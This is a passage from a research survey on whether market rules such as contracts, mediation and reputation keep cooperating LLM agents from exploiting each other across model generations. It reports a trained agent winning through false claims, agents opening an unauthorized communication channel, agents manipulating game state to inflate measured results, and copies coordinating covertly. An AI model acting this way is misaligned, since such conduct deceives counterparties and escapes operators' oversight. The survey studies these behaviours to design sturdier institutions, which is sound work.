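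Piche and colleagues also ran something close to a best-response test. They froze GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort, and trained a Qwen agent to earn as much as possible against it. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen agent was exploiting the larger model, and the gap kept widening. Some of its success came from false claims. When it held scissors and knew the other model held rock, it would say that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. A single training run against GPT-5 Nano, also at low effort, showed a similar pattern.

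When the researchers froze an Advantage Alignment agent instead, the learner came to cooperate and could not earn more than its opponent. The table suggests that this is because a greedy agent earned 30.0 points against this opponent, well below the 41.6 that two Advantage Alignment agents earned with each other.

The rules were identical in both tests, so exploitability depends on the other agents as well as the institution. A marketplace operator who cannot choose its participants should run the test against the most gullible models it expects to admit. Changing the rules might also help. If the software announced whose hand had won, the false claim about scissors would stop working, although a greedy agent could still demand all the coins. The experiment did not test rule changes, but designers could do so by adding one rule at a time, repeating the training procedure, and measuring how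 much the learner's gain shrinks.

A successful attack proves that an institution is exploitable with those agents, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that it is safe, because a better learner might find an exploit that this one missed. Piche and colleagues offer no worst-case guarantee. Their method was also unreliable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down into malformed output.

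### Searching programs and upgrading one agent

Where players submit programs, as in the open-source games discussed earlier, a researcher can search through the possible programs. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a program that makes no random choices and remembers only the last round needs a first move and a reply to each of four possible outcomes. There are 2⁵ = 32 such programs, so the researcher can run every one against a fixed opponent. Longer memories and the ability to read the opponent's code make the list far too long to test in full, so the researcher has to let a language model propose candidates.

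The Kimi K2 agents in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's study did something similar when they rewrote their programs between games. Only the agents told to deceive used feints, while cooperative agents relied heavily on countermeasures and sometimes copied their opponent's approach. The deceivers did not pull substantially ahead, which is mildly reassuring, but each agent could write only ten programs per run. Both sides also kept changing, so neither was searching for the best reply to a fixed opponent. In a tougher test, a model would write thousands of challengers to one fixed program and keep revising the most successful.

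Giving one agent a stronger model is the easiest test to run, because the researcher only has to replace the model and rerun the experiment. The results from mixed groups in Tewolde and colleagues' study suggest what this test could reveal. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged more than it would have received under full cooperation (1.138, on a scale where 1 is the full-cooperation payoff), while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o averaged far less (0.557 and 0.450).

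A smaller model trained to exploit a specific opponent may be more dangerous than a stronger general model. The agent that exploited GPT-OSS-120B had only about 7 billion parameters, but it had trained specifically for that opponent and that game. An operator who tests only with the newest general-purpose model could easily miss a cheap agent built to exploit its marketplace.

### When better-paid models take over

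Tewolde and colleagues also asked how their mechanisms would fare if people switched to the models that earned the most. They started with equal shares of the six model configurations and simulated 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics, a standard way to model evolution in games. Each step multiplies every configuration's share by e raised to 0.1 times its payoff against the current population, then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1. A configuration that keeps earning half a point more than another gains about 5% on it per step, so after 100 steps the ratio of their shares has grown almost 150-fold.

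| Rule | Average payoff with equal shares | After replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, selection removed the more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o, and cooperation, already low, nearly disappeared. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the same selection for higher individual payoffs led to almost full cooperation. The simulation left out reputation because players in the reputation games changed partners every round, so there were no payoffs for fixed match-ups.

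Some models had done well only because weaker ones were present. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B earned the second-highest payoff in the equal mix but finished second from last. These results are good evidence that the three mechanisms do not depend on the presence of weaker models.

The simulation results are weaker evidence than a best-response test would give, because replicator dynamics only changes the shares of six existing configurations. It never creates a new strategy, so the simulation cannot find a profitable deviation that none of the six already uses, however long it runs.

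An invented example shows how this can mislead. Suppose a population plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma with an 80% chance of another round, and half its members play tit-for-tat while the other half always cooperate. Every pairing earns 10 points per player, so the shares never change and the simulation shows full cooperation forever. But a new player who always defects would expect 15 points against an unconditional cooperator and 7 against tit-for-tat, for an average of 11. A best-response test would reveal this gain immediately.

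Three trials per match-up are also little evidence on which to base 1,000 steps of selection, since a lucky result can raise a model's share at every step. Tewolde and colleagues' check of the models' contract proposals is a stronger test in one respect, because it considers every action in the game, including those no model chose. But it assumes the contract is already in force, so it does not test whether an agent could gain by drafting unfair terms or manipulating the vote. The researchers leave testing agents with special training or scaffolding to future work.

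Training can reverse the result for repetition. When Piche and colleagues trained models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with each agent learning only from its own points, every model tested drifted toward mutual defection. Both results are possible because the repeated game has a cooperative equilibrium and one in which everyone defects. Replicator dynamics selects among models that already reciprocate and whose strategies stay fixed. In the training runs, both players' strategies kept changing, and neither agent's updates accounted for its partner's learning.

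How owners improve their agents determines which result is the better guide. If they choose from the models on sale, the replicator simulation roughly describes what they are doing. If they train agents on their own profits, repetition may be much less secure than its score of 0.992 suggests. Researchers could test this by training agents under each mechanism and checking whether contracts and mediation hold up better than repetition.

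Even a trained opponent tests an institution only with the moves that the experiment allows. Deployed agents may not be limited to those moves. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reports that agents communicated through a channel nobody had approved during the July 2026 incident described earlier. Researchers can prepare for some such moves by giving the strongest agent a second account or a simulated private channel to its rivals, then measuring how much more it gains.

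## Which findings carry over to later models

An institution that withstands a trained opponent today will soon have to work with models that did not exist when researchers tested it. Whether it will still work depends on why it worked in the tests. A result may follow from a theorem, from the agents' incentives, from how well the tested models understood the rule, or from a habit of one model. Greater capability should affect each of these differently.

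### What a result rests on

The findings most likely to carry over to later models rest on a theorem whose assumptions the designer can guarantee. For example, an operator can enforce in software the numbering rule that prevents deadlock among the dining philosophers, and the result then holds for any model. The second-price auction nearly meets this condition. The operator controls the payment rule and can test how it is described to bidders, but can't make them care about profit or stop them from colluding. More capable models should behave more as such a theorem predicts, and newer models did bid within an average of 3 cents of their true value under the standard description.

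Other theorems guarantee less. The theorem Tewolde and colleagues prove for their mechanisms does not rule out universal defection. Their proof for reputation also requires all players to judge each other by the same norm. Under this norm, everyone starts with the label "good", and a player becomes "bad" by defecting when all its partners are good. Players cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones.

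A designer cannot make independent agents adopt this norm. But the operator could apply it to the records and publish the labels, which would leave agents less to work out and agree on. The operator would probably have to soften the norm first, because in the proof a single mistake labels a player bad forever.

Many findings rest instead on how agents respond to incentives. If the response passes the diagnostic tests described earlier, such as changing the payoffs while keeping the wording, it should be stronger in more capable models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually submitted truthful lists under deferred acceptance but often misreported under the Boston rule, which can reward a false list. More capable models should be more truthful under deferred acceptance and find more of the profitable lies under the Boston rule. This example only partly passes the tests, because GPT-5.2's misreporting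 also varied with the story in the prompt.

Results can also depend on whether a model understands the rule. GPT-4o often failed to delegate to a mediator when delegating was the better choice. A more capable model should make fewer such mistakes, so the mediator should work better, up to the level that the incentives support. But a newer model can still misread some wordings. Claude Sonnet 5 mistook a reworded second-price auction for a first-price one, while older models did no worse than with the original wording.

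A quirk of a single model can't be predicted from capability. Microsoft's Phi cooperated more with changing partners than with a fixed one, and nothing in the payoffs suggests that its successor will do the same. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) studied frontier models in a simulated economy where agents complete tasks to pay for their own upkeep. Changing how the prompt framed the task, or the role it suggested, could dramatically alter what the models did. Perrault and Wilder therefore expect any one set of these results to be a poor guide to behavior in new settings.

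### GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 under the same rules

*CoopEval* tests two generations of OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, in the same games with the same mix of partners. The table gives each model's average payoff over the four social dilemmas, on the earlier scale from 0 (universal defection) to 1 (full cooperation).

| Rule | GPT-4o | Gain over no mechanism | GPT-5.2 | Gain over no mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
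| None | −0.132 | | 0.143 | |
| Repetition | 0.496 | 0.628 | 0.588 | 0.445 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.344 | 0.476 | 0.325 | 0.182 |
| Reputation, extended record | 0.259 | 0.391 | 0.281 | 0.138 |
| Mediation | 0.243 | 0.375 | 0.760 | 0.617 |
| Contracts | 0.450 | 0.582 | 0.831 | 0.688 |

Every mechanism raised the average scores of both GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, so a designer who had tested only GPT-4o could have correctly predicted that each would help GPT-5.2 on average. Repetition, mediation and contracts also raised both models' payoffs in each of the four games. Reputation was less reliable, because GPT-5.2 earned less in the traveler's dilemma with either version of it than with no mechanism.

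The ranking of the mechanisms changed much more. Repetition worked best for GPT-4o and mediation worst, but contracts worked best for GPT-5.2, followed by mediation. A designer who chose a mechanism by the GPT-4o scores would have ruled out mediation, one of the two that worked best for GPT-5.2.

Delegating to a sound mediator is weakly dominant in the prisoner's dilemma, so mediation should work better as models more reliably pick the action with the higher payoff. With a mediator, GPT-4o averaged 1.31 points in this game and GPT-5.2 averaged 1.92, close to the 2 points each player gets for mutual cooperation. Better understanding may explain only part of the gain, since GPT-4o sometimes randomized on purpose.

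These scores measure what a model earned rather than how often it cooperated, so they depend on its partners. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o scored below 0 because it often cooperated with models that defected, and GPT-5.2 scored above 0 partly because GPT-4o was one of its partners. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player that always defects earns 1 point against each of the five models that also defect and an average of 2 against one that cooperates half the time. Its average across these six is 7/6, or about 1.167 points, the same as GPT-5.2 earned. Without GPT-4o as a partner, GPT-5.2 would earn less even if it played the same way.

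However, GPT-4o's low score with a mediator does not seem to be due to its partners. In the simulation where higher-earning models displaced the others, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 would have earned 0.251 and 0.917, respectively, against the same final population under mediation.

The error margins are wide. GPT-4o scored 0.496 ± 0.176 with repetition and 0.450 ± 0.117 with contracts, which is weak evidence that repetition works better. The margins match the standard error across the four games, so they mostly reflect differences between the games, and comparing mechanisms within each game is more informative. GPT-4o did better with repetition than with mediation in three of the four games, and the reverse was true for GPT-5.2 in three of the four, which supports a real change in the order. But GPT-5.2 did better with contracts than with mediation only in the public goods game, so the order of its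 top two mechanisms could easily switch.

The two models also reasoned differently. GPT-5.2 used its built-in reasoning at a low setting, while GPT-4o was prompted to think step by step. This difference may not matter much, because Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.868 under mediation with reasoning and 0.853 without it. But the comparison covers only one change of generation, between two models from one developer, and the next change could differ.

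### Help that stronger models no longer need

Some interventions lose their effect as models improve. One example comes from GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. In its fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide privately how much to catch, see what everyone took, and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to that limit, but the population collapses if fewer than 5 tons are left.

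When the lake is full, the five agents can take 50 tons in total, or 10 each, and the stock will recover completely. An agent that takes 20 tons earns more that month, but if all five do so, they empty the lake immediately.

Piatti and colleagues also tested a "universalization" prompt, in which they asked agents to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they do and warned that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated these experiments and added several models, with three to five runs for each setup. The table shows how many of the 12 months the lake lasted when all five agents ran on the same model.

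| Model | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini | 1 | 12 |
| Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B | 2 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 7.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B | 1 | 1 |

The strongest models sustained the lake with or without the prompt, most of the smaller ones needed it, and the Llama 2 models failed either way. The prompt would have seemed essential in a test of GPT-3.5 alone and useless in a test of Llama 2 alone. The prompt's effect therefore seems to grow with capability at first and then disappear.

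The stated amount probably explains much of this, because it gives agents the result of a calculation that a strong model can do for itself. A payment for cooperating should not become redundant in the same way, because without it a stronger model still gains by defecting in a one-round social dilemma.

The prompt still increased GPT-4o's catch. Without it, the agents kept the fish from running out by fishing too little, and each caught about 71 of a possible 120 tons over the year. With it, each caught about 116 tons. Survival time doesn't measure this gain, so a designer who recorded only that would have dropped the prompt too early. Wyse and colleagues found a similar ceiling in their board game, where code contracts mainly helped the models that did worst without them.

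Inability doesn't fully explain why smaller models failed, either. Curvo and colleagues rewrote the problem so that agents had to remove trash from a shared house, which they describe as mathematically equivalent to the fishing version. In this version, GPT-4o mini, both Llama 3 models and Llama 2 13B lasted all 12 months without the universalization prompt, so the prompt's benefit for smaller models depended partly on the scenario. The agents sometimes discussed taking turns, which they had not done when fishing. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models had learned customs about sharing household chores, or that they treated losses differently from gains.

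In GovSim too, the outcome depended on which models played together. One GPT-4o mini agent among four DeepSeek-V3 agents overfished in the first month, then agreed to a lower limit, and the fish stock lasted all year. With two GPT-4o mini agents and three DeepSeek-V3 agents, it lasted 6.3 months on average. A rule may still be needed even if the best available models manage without it, because weaker models may still enter the market.

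### The newest models

A search of preprints in October 2026 found no rerun of *CoopEval* or GovSim on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, but it was too brief to rule one out. Tewolde writes that he and his colleagues are now studying whether cooperation can last when stronger agents are present, without exposing weaker ones to exploitation.

The closest evidence comes from *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In one game, teams of five agents pick apples in an orchard where a picked apple can regrow only while others remain nearby. The agents cannot send messages and have to discover some of the rules, such as which apples are worth most. Each team played five trials in the same orchard, and its agents carried their notes from one trial to the next.

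Every team stripped the orchard bare in every trial. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 made it last much longer than the other teams did, but they held back less after the second trial. By then, almost all the agents had noted that saving apples was not worthwhile because others took them. When a single Claude agent played with four other models, it stopped leaving apples to regrow, and its return fell to their level.

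The results from Guo and colleagues do not show that newer models cooperate less than GPT-4 Turbo did in GovSim. In GovSim's fishing scenario, the agents knew how the stock would recover, saw each other's catches and talked every month. Guo and colleagues did not test other institutions, so their results cannot show which of these conditions would have saved the orchard.

Claude's notes suggest a rule worth testing, which is to give each agent its own patch. Other agents could then no longer take the apples it saved, so it would gain by letting them regrow whatever its rivals did. Stronger models should respond to this incentive more reliably than weaker ones. There is less reason to expect a message channel to help, because an agent could promise restraint and still gain by picking every apple it could reach.

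A second game shows why designers should look at who does the work behind a good result. Apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and cleaning takes time away from picking. In a group of five different models, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while two of the others almost stopped. The group collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude one, but Claude earned far less than it did among copies of itself. This outcome may not last in a real market, because Claude's owner would have a reason to switch to a model that cleans less.

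### Agents that can change the rules

In nearly all of these tests, as the previous section noted, agents have only the moves the experiment allows. In *CoopEval*, for example, agents cannot forge a record or cancel a payment. A sceptic can therefore argue that testing ever stronger models in such games reveals nothing about a model that can tamper with the rules. That model would be playing a different game, so trends in earlier models' results could not be extended to it.

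Agents have already shown some of this ability, as when OpenAI's agents opened an unauthorized channel during the July 2026 evaluation. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) also describes a study by Gallego in which agents found ways to manipulate a game's state or bypass its dynamics, which improved the measured results but not the group's actual welfare. Closing unauthorized channels may not be enough. Perrault and Wilder point out that very similar agents may be able to guess where their copies will look for messages.

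This objection applies even to findings backed by a theorem. Truthful bidding is the best strategy in a second-price auction only if the operator applies the payment rule, so the theorem does not cover a bidder that can alter the price it pays. Experiments that prevent agents from tampering with the rules cannot show what agents will do when tampering is possible.

Designers can still compare how hard each rule would be to evade. An agent may be able to escape punishment in a repeated game just by taking a new name, but to escape a contract it has to falsify the record of its actions, block the payment or leave its account empty. Operators can make contracts harder to evade by collecting deposits and by keeping records and payments on systems that agents cannot reach. They can also cap the value of each transaction so that they can cover the loss if these precautions fail. But good results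 in games are not enough reason to go ahead if a single evasion could cause irreparable damage.

### A procedure for the designer

Suppose a marketplace plans to fine sellers for false claims in their listings. The designer should first write down how the fine is supposed to work: a seller reads about it, expects to be caught often enough, works out that lying will cost more than it earns, and stops. Perrault and Wilder recommend drawing such causal paths as a diagram, which also helps reveal other explanations for the same behavior. In this case, the wording of the announcement alone might make sellers cautious.

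The next step is to list the assumptions behind each link. The fine must meet the deterrence condition, and sellers must be able to pay it and unable to return under a new name. The marketplace can secure some of these conditions itself, for example by holding a deposit, but it has to test the others. Sending sellers the announcement without collecting any fines would measure the effect of the wording. Perrault and Wilder advise combining several tests that rely on different assumptions, because any one assumption may be false.

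The designer should then run the comparison with weak, average and strong models from several developers, in groups of copies of the same model and in mixed groups. If stronger sellers respond more to the fine, incentives are a likely cause. If only weaker sellers respond because stronger ones were already honest, the fine may become unnecessary, but only in a market without weak sellers. If only one developer's models respond, and their response doesn't vary consistently with strength, it is probably a quirk of those models.

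The designer should also run the stress tests from the previous section on the rule. For example, the designer could train one seller to earn as much as possible under the fine, and give it a second account and a chance to tamper with a simulated complaint record. If the seller finds a profitable way around the fine, testing another model isn't worthwhile until the designer fixes the rule.

Finally, the designer should record a prediction before developers release the next model. For example, the designer might predict with 90% confidence that the fine will lower false claims by at least 20 percentage points and that the announcement alone will lower them by less than 5. The designer should also name the assumption to doubt first if the prediction fails. Without such a record, the designer can too easily explain any result afterwards. GPT-5.2's better use of mediators looks predictable now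 from the payoffs, but this doesn't show that anyone would have predicted it from GPT-4o's scores.

Designers could publish these predictions on the mechanism cards that Tewolde proposes. After several releases, the cards would show whether findings based on theorems and incentives hold up better than those based on one model's habits. They would also show whether designers are overconfident. If a designer is right to give each of five independent predictions a 90% chance, the chance that three or more will fail is less than 1%.
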